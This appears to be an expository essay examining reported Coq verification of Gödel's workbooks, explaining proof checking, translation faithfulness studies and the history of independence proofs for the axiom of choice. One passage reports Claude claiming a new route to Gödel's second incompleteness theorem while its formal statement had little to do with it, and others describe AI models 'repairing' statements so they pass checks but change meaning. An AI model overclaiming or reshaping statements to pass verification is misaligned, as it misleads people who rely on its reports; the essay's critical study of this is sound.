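- A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- A proof of "every *x* has property P" is a function that takes any *x* and returns a proof that this *x* has P.
- A proof of "some *x* has property P" is a particular *x*, together with a proof that it has P.

For example, the proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is the function that takes a pair (*p*, *q*) and returns (*q*, *p*). Coq checks this by working out the types. Since *p* is a proof of A and *q* is a proof of B, the pair (*q*, *p*) is a proof of "B and A". Checking a longer proof takes more steps, but they are just as mechanical.

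People rarely write these objects by hand. They give Coq a series of commands called tactics, and Coq assembles the proof from them. When the user closes the proof with the command `Qed`, a small core program checks the whole finished object. As long as the core is correct, a false proof won't get through, even if the tactics contain bugs or an unreliable AI model writes the commands. According to *Introduction and Contents*, the opening of the Rocq manual, mathematicians have used the program to verify the proof of the four colour theorem (four colours are enough for any map).

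Coq lets users add axioms without checking whether they are true. Coq's *Assumptions* explains that the program accepts an axiom if its type is correct and its name is not already in use. Someone could therefore cheat by declaring the theorem itself as an axiom and "proving" it in one line. The command `Print Assumptions`, which Coq's *Vernacular commands* describes, would reveal this because it lists all the axioms that a proof uses. If von Plato published the command's output for the 600 or so verified statements, logicians could see which axioms each proof depends on.

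A successful check therefore establishes that a formal statement follows from the listed assumptions. It leaves three questions open:

- Does the formal statement mean what Gödel wrote?
- Is the proof Gödel's or Claude's?
- Is the result new to mathematics?

### What is a repair?

The following example does not come from the workbooks. A function *f* from A to B is a surjection if for every *b* in B there is some *a* in A with *f*(*a*) = *b*. A right inverse of *f* is a function *g* from B to A with *f*(*g*(*b*)) = *b* for every *b* in B. If *f* sends each sock to the pair it belongs to, a right inverse picks one sock from every pair.

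Most mathematicians would accept without hesitation that every surjection has a right inverse. In Coq, the claim looks like this:

```
forall (A B : Type) (f : A -> B),
  (forall b, exists a, f a = b) ->
  exists g : B -> A, forall b, f (g b) = b
```

The second line says that *f* is a surjection, and the third that it has a right inverse.

Plain Coq can neither prove nor refute this, because the claim is true in some models of Coq's type theory and false in others. It is independent of plain Coq, just as the axiom of choice is independent of ZF. The natural attempt at a proof is to take a *b*, look inside the proof that some *a* has *f*(*a*) = *b*, and let *g*(*b*) be that *a*. This fails because Coq allows a user to look inside such a proof only while proving another statement, not while defining a function.

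The repair is to assume a form of choice that Coq's library calls functional choice. Under this axiom, if for every *x* there is some *y* that stands in the relation R to it, then there is a function that maps each *x* to such a *y*. Let *x* range over B and *y* over A, and let R hold between *b* and *a* when *f*(*a*) = *b*. The condition then means that *f* is a surjection, and the conclusion means that it has a right inverse. Coq accepts this proof, and `Print Assumptions` lists the axiom behind it.

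Rocq's *Library Coq.Logic.IndefiniteDescription* derives functional choice from an axiom stronger than choice. A user who imported that file would get a valid proof that assumes more than it needs to.

Narrowing the claim also repairs it. Suppose A is the whole numbers and there is a method for deciding whether two members of B are equal. Then *g*(*b*) can be the smallest number *n* with *f*(*n*) = *b*, which a computer can find by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. This version has a proof in plain Coq, though it covers far fewer functions.

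If the author took the axiom of choice for granted, adding it as an assumption only spells out what the author meant. But if the claim is true only for whole numbers, the author overlooked something. Both would count as repairs in von Plato's tally, so the figure of 200 could include many statements that had nothing wrong with them by the standards of the 1940s.

In the parts of the workbooks on intuitionism, the choice of assumptions can change what the check means. Suppose Gödel claimed that an intuitionist would accept some proof of a theorem. A Coq proof that uses the general rule that every statement is either true or false would not support this claim, even if it proves the theorem. Some assumptions also contradict each other. Forster (2020) charts which assumptions imply one another and which are incompatible, with all results checked in Coq. For example, one of Brouwer's principles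 about continuity contradicts the rule that every statement is true or false, so one could prove anything by assuming both.

### A contradiction in Gödel's ontological argument

Computers had already found a hidden contradiction of this kind in Gödel's notes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote out a logical argument for the existence of God in 1970 and mentioned it in a footnote to his list of unpublished work. The argument is about "positive" properties, roughly those that are good to have, and defines God as a being with all of them.

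Two computer scientists, Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo, translated the argument for automated provers, which are programs that search for proofs. In 2013 one of these, LEO-II, derived a contradiction from Gödel's axioms and definitions. Its output was so hard to read that the two researchers took a long time to work out the reason, and they published their explanation in 2016.

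The trouble was in the definition of an essence. In Gödel's notes, a property φ is an essence of *x* if, for every property ψ that *x* has, it is necessary that everything with φ also has ψ. This leads to a contradiction as follows:

1. Consider the property of being different from oneself. Nothing can have it, so it is trivially true that everything with this property has any other property you like. By Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of every object.
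2. Gödel says that *x* exists necessarily if, for each essence of *x*, it is necessary that something has that essence.
3. If anything existed necessarily, it would follow that something has to be different from itself. This is impossible, so nothing can exist necessarily.
4. But one of Gödel's axioms says that necessary existence is a positive property, and his other axioms imply that something could have any given positive property. So something could exist necessarily, which contradicts step 3.

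The logician Dana Scott had written down his own version of the argument after Gödel showed it to him. His definition of an essence also requires that *x* itself have φ. This blocks step 1, since no object is different from itself. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo used another program to show that Scott's version is consistent.

Philosophers had debated the argument for more than forty years without noticing that the missing clause made Gödel's version contradictory. This makes it more believable that one wrong definition could also have spoiled his work on the axiom of choice. The case also shows that a successful check can mislead. Contradictory axioms imply everything, so Coq would have accepted proofs from Gödel's 1970 axioms both that God exists and that God does not. Someone therefore needs to make sure, for each of the 400 statements verified as stated, that the assumptions do not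 contradict each other.

### Do the formal statements match Gödel's?

Before Coq can check a statement, someone has to translate it into Coq's formal language. *MathAtlas* (2026), a collection of graduate-level mathematics for testing such translations, defines a translation as faithful if it has the same mathematical meaning as the original. Coq can't check whether a translation is faithful because it receives only the translation.

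Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often AI models get translations wrong. They gave the models 227 statements from university textbooks to translate for Lean, a proof assistant similar to Coq. One true statement was that any non-empty set of square matrices that contains all products and inverses of its members also contains the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. A model translated this almost word for word. But when a matrix has no inverse, Lean's library uses the zero matrix instead. The formal statement is therefore false, because the set that contains only the zero matrix meets its conditions but does not contain the identity.

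If something like this happened to one of Gödel's statements, it could end up among the 50 false ones or the 200 repaired ones, and Gödel would get the blame for a translation error. A translation error can also make a statement too easy to prove, which is harder to notice. Some of the models Zhang and colleagues tested wrote statements that were true regardless of the mathematics, or that had conditions nothing could meet. If one of Gödel's statements were mistranslated in this way, it would probably end up among the 400 "verified as stated".

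The error rate has fallen sharply with newer models. Zhang and colleagues first tested a system based on GPT-5.2 that could look things up and use Lean's error messages to correct its output. Lean accepted 198 of its 227 translations as well formed, but human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of these (27%) had the wrong meaning. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, even without tools. The researchers found one error in GPT-6 Astra's well-formed translations (0.5%) and three in Claude's (1.4%). These are minimum figures, because the researchers reviewed only the translations that an AI judge had rejected.

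At the newer models' error rates, 663 statements would contain between 3 and 9 mistranslations, compared with about 180 at the older system's rate. A Claude model from September 2026 is probably much closer to the low end. But those rates were measured on textbook statements, which are tidier than Gödel's notes and which the models may have seen in training, so the true number could easily be higher than 9.

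Repaired statements need the most careful checking. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 access to Lean's error messages, the number of well-formed translations rose from 54 to 203, but the number that two AI judges accepted as faithful rose only from 45 to 127. In many cases, the repaired statement passed Lean's checks but no longer meant the same thing. A model trying to get one of Gödel's statements through Coq can go wrong in the same way. If it adds an assumption to make the statement provable, the new statement may be trivial or about something Gödel wasn't considering.

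If von Plato had asked an AI model to check the translations, it might have missed defects. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on this task in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*. They gave the models 460 translations, with the definitions and conventions from the surrounding text, and asked them to match each phrase with its formal counterpart and mark any defects. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found all the defects in only 34% of the flawed translations. It did especially badly on defects that depended on the surrounding text, failing to make the right connection for 69% of them.

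One example comes from a linear algebra textbook that allows the scalars to be real or complex numbers. This convention is stated on an early page, and a later theorem relies on it without repeating it. In a collection of translations by experts, the formal version of the theorem covered only the complex case, and other experts later corrected it. Gödel's notes probably contain many similar cases, since he had no reader to remind of conventions he had fixed in earlier notebooks.

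Feng and colleagues also withheld the surrounding text from some examples, so that nobody could tell whether the translation was right. The best model recognized this in 28% of those cases. When a notebook fragment's definitions are missing, "impossible to tell" will sometimes be the correct answer, and von Plato's tally has no category for it.

People make these mistakes too. *ReForm* (2025) found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written statements in one widely used collection and 38.5% of those in another. Von Plato had only a few weeks to compare hundreds of formal statements with the originals.

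The most relevant warning comes from the computer-checked proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem that Claude wrote earlier in 2026. *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026) describes a failed first attempt. Claude worked alone for several days from a published paper that contained a false theorem. It couldn't prove that theorem, but announced that it had found another route to Gödel's result. Coquand was impressed until he read the formal statement, which had very little to do with Gödel's theorem.

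A similar problem came up when he switched to a better source. The proof uses a function that lists everything the system can prove. Claude's specification required the list to contain every provable statement, but did not exclude statements the system can't prove. Suppose the list included 0 = 1. A system that could prove "0 = 1 is not on the list" would then contradict itself, and the second incompleteness theorem would follow in a line or two. The final statement looked right and the proof was valid, but a definition the statement depended on was wrong.

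Coquand could catch this because he knew what the theorem should say and the definitions were about strings of symbols, which are fairly easy to inspect. Checking von Plato's files would mean reading the definitions behind hundreds of statements from several fields, and some of those definitions would have no textbook version to compare them with. Statements *about* proof are the most demanding. To say in Coq that ZF can't prove something, one first has to define formulas, the axioms of ZF and what counts as a proof from them. *Mechanised Metamathematics* (Kirst 2022) shows that this is possible, using Coq to study incompleteness and properties of the axiom of choice, but that work took a doctoral thesis.

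### Whose proofs did Coq check?

Coq accepts any valid proof, so a statement counts as verified even if Gödel wrote down only a one-line idea and Claude supplied the whole proof.

Finding out how often this happened would require knowing how far Gödel had got with each of the 400 statements that passed as stated. If he had written full proofs of most of them, the check largely confirms his work. If most were only ideas, it mainly shows that he had good judgement about what was true and that Claude can prove theorems. Either is possible, because the published figures include the number of statements that passed but not how many of those had a full proof in the notes.

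Even a full proof on paper leaves out many steps that a formal proof needs, and whoever fills them in may also replace an argument that doesn't work. One way to detect such a replacement is to list the main steps of Gödel's proof and look for each in the Coq file. If Coq still accepts the proof after someone deletes the part that corresponds to Gödel's central idea, the proof doesn't depend on that idea and isn't really his.

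### Are any of the results new?

A statement can be correct, faithfully translated and proved by Gödel without being new. The workbooks contain exercises as well as research, and logicians have had more than eighty years to find the same results.

Von Plato says the workbooks contain ideas that anticipate results of the 1970s and 1980s, which led him to tell The Guardian that Gödel was far ahead of his time, as Life.ru reported. He also says they contain 14 unexplored topics in logic. The reports don't name any of these topics or later results.

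The claim that Gödel anticipated later results is plausible because scholars had already found one example without AI, a result on computable functions that Howard published in 1970. But if scholars already knew most of von Plato's examples, Claude added less than the reports suggest.

Testing whether Gödel anticipated a later result requires the notebook page, its date and the later paper. The date matters because Gödel added to some of the notebooks afterwards. The test would also have to rule out that the result was already known in the 1940s, in which case Gödel may have been taking notes on something he had read.

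The next step is to compare the two statements, and a proof assistant could help. Zhang and colleagues used Lean to test whether two translations of the same textbook statement were equivalent, by looking for a proof of each from the other. Historians could do the same with Gödel's statement and the later theorem. Any two proved theorems trivially imply each other, because one can ignore the first and prove the second, so Zhang and colleagues required each proof to use the statement it started from. They confirmed 113 of 183 pairs this way, and the other 70 remained undecided. Gödel had the result if the later theorem follows easily from what he wrote, but he had at most a related idea if deriving it takes most of the 1970s paper.

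The 14 topics are harder to assess, partly because the outlets disagree about what "unexplored" means. Radar Digital wrote of topics in logic not yet explored, Life.ru wrote that they had hardly been developed, and InternetUA wrote that apparently nobody had studied them since the 1940s. Von Plato may have meant only that nobody had studied what Gödel wrote about them.

If he did mean that logicians have missed these topics altogether, a single paper on one of them would refute the claim for that topic. Such a paper may be hard to find, because logicians since Gödel have invented their own terms, and a topic that looks untouched may have a large literature under another name. Von Plato is an expert on the history of logic and on proofs, but no one person can know all the research of the last eighty years in set theory, computability and algebra. A published list of the 14 topics, with a paragraph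 on each, would let specialists in those fields recognize anything they already know.

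## How is the axiom of choice shown to be independent?

Von Plato claims that Gödel was one definition away from proving that ZF cannot prove the axiom of choice. Independence also requires that ZF cannot refute the axiom, which Gödel did prove and publish. As Blass and Kulshreshtha explain in *A Gentle Introduction to the Axiom of Choice* (2025), the first result addresses the worry that the axiom is redundant because ZF already implies it, and the second addresses the worry that adding it to ZF produces a contradiction.

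Proving independence requires two models of ZF, one where the axiom holds and one where it fails. On the usual assumption that ZF is consistent, logicians start with a universe of sets that satisfies ZF and alter it. In the 1930s Gödel removed sets until choice had to hold. In 1963 Cohen added new sets and then removed some of them, so that choice failed. He borrowed the removal step from a 1922 proof that had nearly settled the question.

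### Gödel's universe of definable sets

Set theorists picture the universe as growing in stages. Stage 0 is empty, and each later stage contains every set whose members all come from the stage before. Stage 1 contains only the empty set, stage 2 contains two sets, stage 3 four, stage 4 sixteen and stage 5 65,536. Stage ω (omega) comes after all the finite stages and collects everything in them. Stages ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on follow without end. The numbers that label the stages are called ordinals, and they continue beyond the finite numbers.

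Stage ω contains all the whole numbers, so stage ω + 1 contains every set of whole numbers, including those that nobody could describe. Gödel's constructible universe, called *L*, is built in levels numbered the same way, but it admits only definable sets. A set enters at the next level if some formula picks out its members from the current level. The formula may use particular sets from that level, called parameters, and its "all" and "some" refer only to sets in that level.

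For example, the set {2, 7, 11} enters at a finite level, because "*x* is 2, 7 or 11" defines it. The set of even numbers enters at level ω + 1, because "*x* is a whole number that is twice some whole number" defines it. An endless series of coin tosses also gives a set, which contains every *n* for which the *n*th toss comes up heads. A formula has finite length, so it can't list infinitely many results, and for most such sets no shorter description exists. Some of these sets may enter *L* later, when there are more sets to use as parameters, and others may never enter.

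Because every member of *L* has a definition, one can put them all in order. Formulas are finite strings of symbols, so they form a list, with shorter ones first and an alphabetical rule for those of equal length. Two sets in *L* then compare as follows:

1. The set that enters at the earlier level comes first.
2. If both enter at the same level, the one with the earlier defining formula comes first.
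3. If the same formula defines both from different parameters, the one with the earlier parameters comes first. The parameters come from lower levels, which are already in order.

A set usually has many definitions, so the comparison uses its earliest one. Under this ordering, every non-empty collection of sets has a first member. The axiom of choice follows, because we can pick the first member of each set in a collection. In *L*, even the two socks in a pair have different definitions, so we can choose the sock with the earlier definition, just as we can choose the left shoe from a pair of shoes.

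Blass and Kulshreshtha point out that it is odd for the axiom of choice to hold in a universe made of definable sets, because mathematicians need the axiom to produce sets that they can't define. It holds there because the definitions can be put in order, so one can choose from each nonempty set the member whose definition comes first.

Gödel still had to prove that *L* obeys the ZF axioms, and that repeating the construction using only the sets in *L* produces all of *L*. The second point matters because the ordering argument assumes that every set is constructible, and some notions change meaning when fewer sets are available. For example, "is empty" means the same in *L* as in the full universe, but "the set of all sets of whole numbers" may not, since *L* may lack some of those sets. Gödel had to show that "is constructible" also keeps its meaning in *L*. Set theorists call such notions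 absolute.

Together, these facts turn any contradiction in ZF with choice into a contradiction in ZF alone. Throughout the proof of the first contradiction, we replace "there is a set" with "there is a set in *L*" and "for all sets" with "for all sets in *L*". ZF proves the restricted version of each axiom the proof uses, including choice, so it also proves the contradiction at the end. Gödel emphasized that one "could actually" construct the second contradiction from the first.

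The continuum hypothesis also holds in *L*. Gödel showed that each set of whole numbers in *L* enters at a level with only countably many levels below it, meaning one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each such level contains only countably many sets, and the number of such levels is the smallest uncountable size. So in *L*, no size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers.

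The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the result on choice to 1935 and the one on the continuum hypothesis to 1937. In 1939, Gödel published a first version of the proofs that left out many details, including the argument that the construction gives the same result inside *L*. He supplied them in a 1940 monograph.

### Fraenkel's proof with atoms

*L* doesn't help with the other half, because choice can fail only where some objects can't be told apart. In 1922 Abraham Fraenkel, the F in ZF, obtained such objects by using atoms, which have no members but are not the empty set. In a theory with atoms, the axiom that things with the same members are equal has to be slightly weaker, applying only to sets.

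We start with infinitely many atoms arranged in pairs, {*a*₁, *b*₁}, {*a*₂, *b*₂}, {*a*₃, *b*₃} and so on. We then build a universe in stages as before, but with the atoms at stage 0. The universe must leave out every choice function for the pairs while keeping enough sets that the other axioms still hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice* gives the proof, which has three ingredients.

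The first is a swap, which exchanges the two atoms in one or more of the pairs, possibly infinitely many, and leaves the other pairs alone. A swap acts on a set by acting on its members, their members, and so on down to the atoms. Swapping the first pair turns {*a*₁, *a*₂} into {*b*₁, *a*₂} but leaves {*a*₁, *b*₁} unchanged, because a set has no order. If *x* is a member of *y*, then *x* after the swap is a member of *y* after the swap. A swap therefore preserves every fact stated in terms of membership.

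Next comes the idea of a finite support. This is a finite collection of pairs such that every swap that leaves those pairs alone also leaves the object alone. Some objects have one and others don't:

| Object | Finite support |
|---|---|
| The atom *a*₃ | pair 3 |
| {*a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, *a*₄, *a*₅} | pairs 1 to 5 |
| Any one pair {*a*ₙ, *b*ₙ} | no pairs needed |
| The numbered list of all the pairs | no pairs needed |
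| Any set of whole numbers | no pairs needed |
| {*a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, …} | does not exist |

The last set has no finite support because swapping the two members of any pair changes it, and every finite collection of pairs leaves out some pair that can still be swapped.

Finally, Fraenkel's model keeps an object only if the object, its members, their members and so on all have finite supports. Checking only the object itself would not be enough. For example, the set of all choice functions for the pairs has a finite support, because a swap turns each choice function into another and so leaves the set as a whole unchanged. But no choice function in the set has a finite support.

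The proof that choice fails in this model is now short:

1. Suppose the model contains a function *f* that picks one atom from every pair. Then *f* has a finite support.
2. There are infinitely many pairs, so some pair {*a*ₙ, *b*ₙ} lies outside the support.
3. Swap *a*ₙ and *b*ₙ and leave every other atom alone. This swap does not change *f*, because it leaves the support alone. It does not change the pair {*a*ₙ, *b*ₙ} either.
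4. Suppose *f* picks *a*ₙ from this pair. Swaps preserve facts about membership, so *f* after the swap picks *b*ₙ from the pair after the swap.
5. But *f* and the pair are the same as before, so *f* picks both *a*ₙ and *b*ₙ, which is impossible. The same happens if one supposes that *f* picks *b*ₙ.

For example, if the support of *f* consists of the first hundred pairs, *f* can choose an element from each of those pairs but not from pair 101. The model must contain functions that choose from only the first hundred pairs, because the other axioms imply that one can choose from finitely many sets.

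Showing that the other axioms hold takes more work, but the idea is simple. For example, if *x* and *y* have finite supports, then the two supports together form a finite support for {*x*, *y*}, so the model contains that set too. The finite exceptions are essential. Blass and Kulshreshtha consider a model that keeps only the objects that no permutation changes. It would contain the set of all atoms but none of the atoms themselves, so it would have two different sets without members, which even the weakened axiom forbids.

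### Why the proof did not settle the question for ZF

ZF has no atoms, because its axioms make the empty set the only thing without members. Two different socks would therefore need different members. Every set in ZF is a pure set, one with no atoms anywhere inside it. Permuting atoms leaves every pure set unchanged, so Fraenkel's model contains all the pure sets of the original universe. The real numbers, for example, are pure sets in the usual constructions, so if they have a well-ordering in the original universe, they still have one in the model.

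The method still produced useful results. Andrzej Mostowski used it in 1939 to show that, in set theory with atoms, the axiom of choice does not follow even from the assumption that every set has a linear ordering. In the 1950s Elliott Mendelson, Joseph Shoenfield and Ernst Specker independently found ways to do without atoms, but they had to give up foundation, the axiom that rules out, for example, a set whose only member is itself. So for forty years after Fraenkel's proof, nobody had ruled out that ZF proves the axiom of choice. Gödel made his own attempt to prove independence during that time.

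### Cohen's forcing

Cohen replaced the atoms with ordinary sets that are nearly as hard to tell apart. He got these sets by enlarging a countable model *M* of ZF in which choice holds. *M* contains only countably many sets of whole numbers, so there are many others he could add.

A poorly chosen new set *x* could encode how far the ordinals of *M* go, and the enlarged collection would then violate ZF. Cohen therefore built *x* from conditions, which are finite pieces of information about *x*, such as "3 and 8 are in *x*, and 5 is not". Another condition extends this one if it keeps all that information and perhaps adds more, such as "12 is in *x*".

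One such requirement is that *x* differ from the set of even numbers. A condition settles only finitely many numbers, so one can always extend it to meet this requirement, for example by putting into *x* an odd number it leaves unsettled. A set is generic if it meets every requirement that can be defined in *M* and that every condition can be extended to meet. Because *M* is countable, there are only countably many such requirements, so one can build a generic set by meeting them one after another. This set is not in *M*, because the argument about the even numbers works for any set of whole numbers in *M*.

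A condition *forces* a statement if the statement holds in the enlarged model for every generic set that fits the condition. Cohen proved that whenever a statement is true in the enlarged model, some condition that fits *x* forces it. A finite amount of information about *x* is therefore enough to guarantee any given fact about the enlarged model, which makes the method workable.

To make choice fail, Cohen needed infinitely many new sets. In one version, for each number *n* there are two infinite groups of these sets, *A*ₙ and *B*ₙ, which correspond to the two socks in a pair. This version uses groups because there is a rule for choosing between two different sets of whole numbers: find the smallest number that belongs to only one of them, and pick the set that contains it. Nobody has a comparable rule for choosing between two infinite groups of such sets.

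Choice still holds in the model enlarged by adding the groups, so Cohen used Fraenkel's idea and removed everything that was not symmetric enough. The permutations now rearrange the new sets within their groups, or exchange all of *A*ₙ with all of *B*ₙ, and they rearrange the conditions to match. An object stays only if it has a finite support among the new sets, as do its members, their members, and so on. The remaining objects form the symmetric submodel, which obeys ZF.

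Choice fails there for nearly the same reason as before:

1. Suppose *f* picks one group from each pair {*A*ₙ, *B*ₙ}. Since *f* has a finite support, there is an *n* for which the support contains nothing from *A*ₙ or *B*ₙ.
2. Suppose *f* picks *A*ₙ from this pair. Some condition *p* forces this.
3. Because *p* is finite, it gives information about only finitely many sets in the two groups, say the first ten in each. Take a permutation that exchanges *A*ₙ with *B*ₙ and moves those sets to places beyond the tenth in the other group.
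4. This permutation leaves *f* and the pair alone, but turns *p* into a condition *q* that forces *f* to pick *B*ₙ.
5. *p* and *q* concern different sets in these two groups and agree about everything else. They therefore can't conflict, and some condition extends both. It forces *f* to pick both *A*ₙ and *B*ₙ, which is impossible.

Fraenkel could exchange two atoms and nothing else changed. Cohen's sets do have members, so exchanging them changes what one knows about them. The third and fifth steps deal with this by using the fact that a condition is finite:

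| | Fraenkel | Cohen |
|---|---|---|
| The "socks" | atoms | infinite groups of new sets of whole numbers |
| What the permutations move | atoms | new sets and the conditions about them |
| What the model keeps | objects with a finite support among the atoms | objects with a finite support among the new sets |
| The contradiction | one function picks both atoms | one condition forces *f* to pick both groups |

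Karagila and Schilhan (2026) write in *Towards a theory of symmetric extensions* that symmetric submodels are still one of the main tools for studying mathematics without choice, but that logicians have understood them much less well than forcing itself. Until recently, for example, logicians had no general theory of how to repeat the construction many times in a row. Karagila and Schilhan also prove in ZF that every set belongs to a symmetric extension of a certain inner universe of definable sets in which choice holds, so Cohen's combination of forcing and symmetry has a role beyond building strange examples.

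### Truth values between true and false

Dana Scott and Robert Solovay soon found another way to present forcing, and Gödel later likened his own method to it. Their version changes what it means for a statement about sets to be true, and it does not need a countable model or a generic set.

Suppose a coin toss for each whole number decides whether that number goes into *x*. The truth value of a statement is the collection of all infinite sequences of tosses that make it true, and two collections count as the same if they differ only by a set of probability zero. The value of "5 is in *x*" is the collection of sequences in which toss 5 comes up heads, which has probability one half. The value of "5 is in *x* and 7 is not" is the part of this collection in which toss 7 comes up tails, which has probability one quarter. "Or" combines two collections, and "not" takes everything outside a collection.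 A statement has value 1 if its collection includes all sequences, and value 0 if its collection is empty.

The statement "*x* is the set of even numbers" has value 0, because the coin would have to produce one particular infinite sequence. The same is true for any other set that existed beforehand. The values form a complete Boolean algebra, so any number of statements can be joined with "or", and if each has value 0, the joined statement does too. So "*x* is one of the old sets" has value 0, although "*x* is a set of whole numbers" has value 1. This makes *x* a new set, without anyone having to construct it.

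Cohen's conditions become truth values. The condition "5 is in *x* and 7 is not" corresponds to a quarter of the sequences, and it forces a statement exactly when the statement's value includes that quarter.

*From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (2021) explains that, by Scott and Solovay's theorem, every statement provable in ZF with choice has value 1. To show that a statement is unprovable, one therefore looks for a Boolean algebra in which its value is less than 1. For the continuum hypothesis, it is enough to toss coins for more new sets at once than there are real numbers to begin with.

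The axiom of choice has value 1 in all of these universes if it held in the original one, so the proof must again restrict attention to a symmetric part, this time using permutations that act on the truth values. Blass and Kulshreshtha describe forcing in this form because it is simpler than Cohen's original version and leads to the same results.

### What changes in type theory

Gödel's own attempt was in type theory rather than ZF. In the type theories that logicians used in the 1930s and 1940s, each object has a fixed level. Individuals are at level 0, sets of individuals at level 1, sets of those sets at level 2, and so on through the finite levels. All members of a set must come from the same level, and nothing corresponds to stage ω + 1 in ZF, where the construction continues after infinitely many steps.

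The axiom of choice becomes a series of axioms, one for each level, and the lowest may be provable. For example, if the individuals are the whole numbers, one can choose a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets of individuals by taking the smallest number.

The difficulty of an independence proof depends on what the theory assumes about its individuals. If it requires only that there are infinitely many, they can serve as Fraenkel's atoms, and his proof carries over with few changes. But if the individuals are the whole numbers, each has its own place in the order, so swapping any two changes the order. The proof then has to construct indistinguishable objects at a higher level, which is the problem Cohen solved for ZF.

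Cohen's result also covers these type theories, because ZF can prove everything that they can. In his model, choice already fails for a collection at level 4. The whole numbers are at level 0, the new sets at level 1, the groups at level 2, the pairs of groups at level 3 and the collection of all the pairs at level 4. An independence proof for type theory alone is a weaker result than Cohen's, because ZF has stronger axioms, which might prove something that type theory can't.

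The modern type theory behind proof assistants such as Coq and Lean can be stronger than ZF. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) uses it to prove that ZF is consistent, assuming that every statement is either true or false but not assuming choice. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF can't prove its own consistency unless ZF is inconsistent. The proof is more than 2,000 lines long and was checked in Lean. It avoids Lean's standard mathematics library, which uses the axiom of choice so freely that Lean's list of the proof's assumptions couldn't have shown that choice was unnecessary.

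"Independent in type theory" can therefore mean different things. A Coq file about Gödel's proof has to use Coq's own type theory to reason about another system, which might be Gödel's type theory or ZF, so a reader needs to know which system the final theorem is about.

### Proofs that computers have checked

The first half of the independence proof had been formalized in the proof assistant Isabelle well before 2020. *The Relative Consistency of the Axiom of Choice Mechanized Using Isabelle/ZF* (Paulson, 2021) divides Gödel's argument into four tasks: define *L*, show that it obeys ZF, show that constructing *L* inside *L* gives all of *L*, and derive the axiom of choice. The last task was fairly easy. To order the sets in *L*, Paulson first had to order lists of parameters, and his proof that any two lists are comparable takes 14 lines of commands.

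Constructing *L* inside *L* was by far the hardest part. Textbooks do this with general arguments about all formulas at once. Paulson worked inside set theory, where such arguments were not available, so he had to rewrite each notion used in the construction in terms of membership and prove separately that its meaning does not change in *L*. One ZF axiom is an infinite family, with an instance for each formula, and he had to prove about 35 instances individually. Gödel had remarked that one could avoid the general arguments by taking the trouble to prove each case, and Paulson did so after a colleague had put much effort into an earlier attempt that failed.

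Paulson proved that "every set is constructible" holds in *L*, and that this statement implies choice. But he had to express the statement differently in each proof, so he could not combine them in Isabelle into the single theorem that choice holds in *L*. He thought that this would require defining set theory itself as a proof system inside the proof assistant.

Han and van Doorn took this kind of approach to the continuum hypothesis in Lean. They defined formulas, proofs and the axioms of set theory inside Lean, so their final theorem is about what the axioms can prove. *A formalization of forcing and the unprovability of the continuum hypothesis* (2019) uses forcing to show that ZF with choice can't prove the hypothesis. *A Formal Proof of the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (2020) completes the independence proof by showing that ZF with choice can't disprove it either. The problem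 had been one of the last six open entries on a well-known list of 100 theorems for proof assistants.

Han and van Doorn chose Scott and Solovay's version of forcing because it let them skip countable models and generic sets, and because they could develop its parts separately. Keeping track of all the truth values by hand is often tedious, but they wrote programs that did most of it. In the second half, they forced the continuum hypothesis to be true instead of using *L*. This was harder than the first half because it needed far more set theory.

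A group at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina stayed closer to the textbooks. *Formalization of Forcing in Isabelle/ZF* (2020) reorganized Paulson's library and proved the basic theorems about forcing over countable models. *The formal verification of the ctm approach to forcing* (2022) then constructed models in which the continuum hypothesis holds and models in which it fails. It also identified a small number of instances of ZF's replacement axiom that are enough for forcing. Like Paulson's work, it did not formalize the notions of proof and consistency, so the last step from "there is a model" to "ZF cannot prove it" is not computer-checked.

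Forcing was still a major undertaking in September 2026. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) describe a general framework for it in Lean as a goal they haven't begun work on for set theory. They consider Han and van Doorn's method less widely applicable. One option is the textbook approach, which assumes a countable model of a particular kind, a stronger assumption than consistency. The other is to translate proofs directly, so that any contradiction in the new theory becomes a contradiction in the old one. This would assume less and give a practical procedure for the translation, but it would require reasoning about formal proofs inside set theory, which they expect to be too complicated unless they find a way around it.

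None of these projects checked Cohen's half of the proof for the axiom of choice. Paulson checked Gödel's half, and the work on forcing was about the continuum hypothesis, whose independence proof does not need a symmetric submodel. A Coq proof that choice is independent could reuse many of the ideas, but would also have to construct the symmetric submodel.

The labour of formalizing a proof is no longer much of an obstacle. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes how three AI engineers and a group of mathematicians formalized a much longer proof, about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. They began preparing in May 2026, had a paper out by October, and spent about $25,000 on AI subscriptions and rented servers. At that pace, von Plato and Claude could well have formalized an independence proof in a few weeks if they had a correct argument to start from.

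## Had Gödel proved the independence of the axiom of choice in the 1940s?

Gödel probably hadn't proved it, even on von Plato's account. Von Plato thinks the workbooks contain nearly all of a proof, but the argument Gödel wrote down doesn't work, because one of its definitions is wrong. How close Gödel came depends on which definition is wrong and which theorem he was trying to prove, and von Plato has made neither public. The best clues to the theorem come from letters Gödel wrote in the 1960s.

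### What did Gödel claim?

Cohen wrote to Gödel in April and May 1963, the year of his proofs, and Gödel replied twice in June, according to endnotes on the website redian.news. In 1966, Cohen received a Fields Medal at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Moscow. The official citation credits him with using forcing to prove the independence of the axiom of choice and of a generalized form of the continuum hypothesis, according to Callard and Yourgrau's *Who Proved the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis?* (2025).

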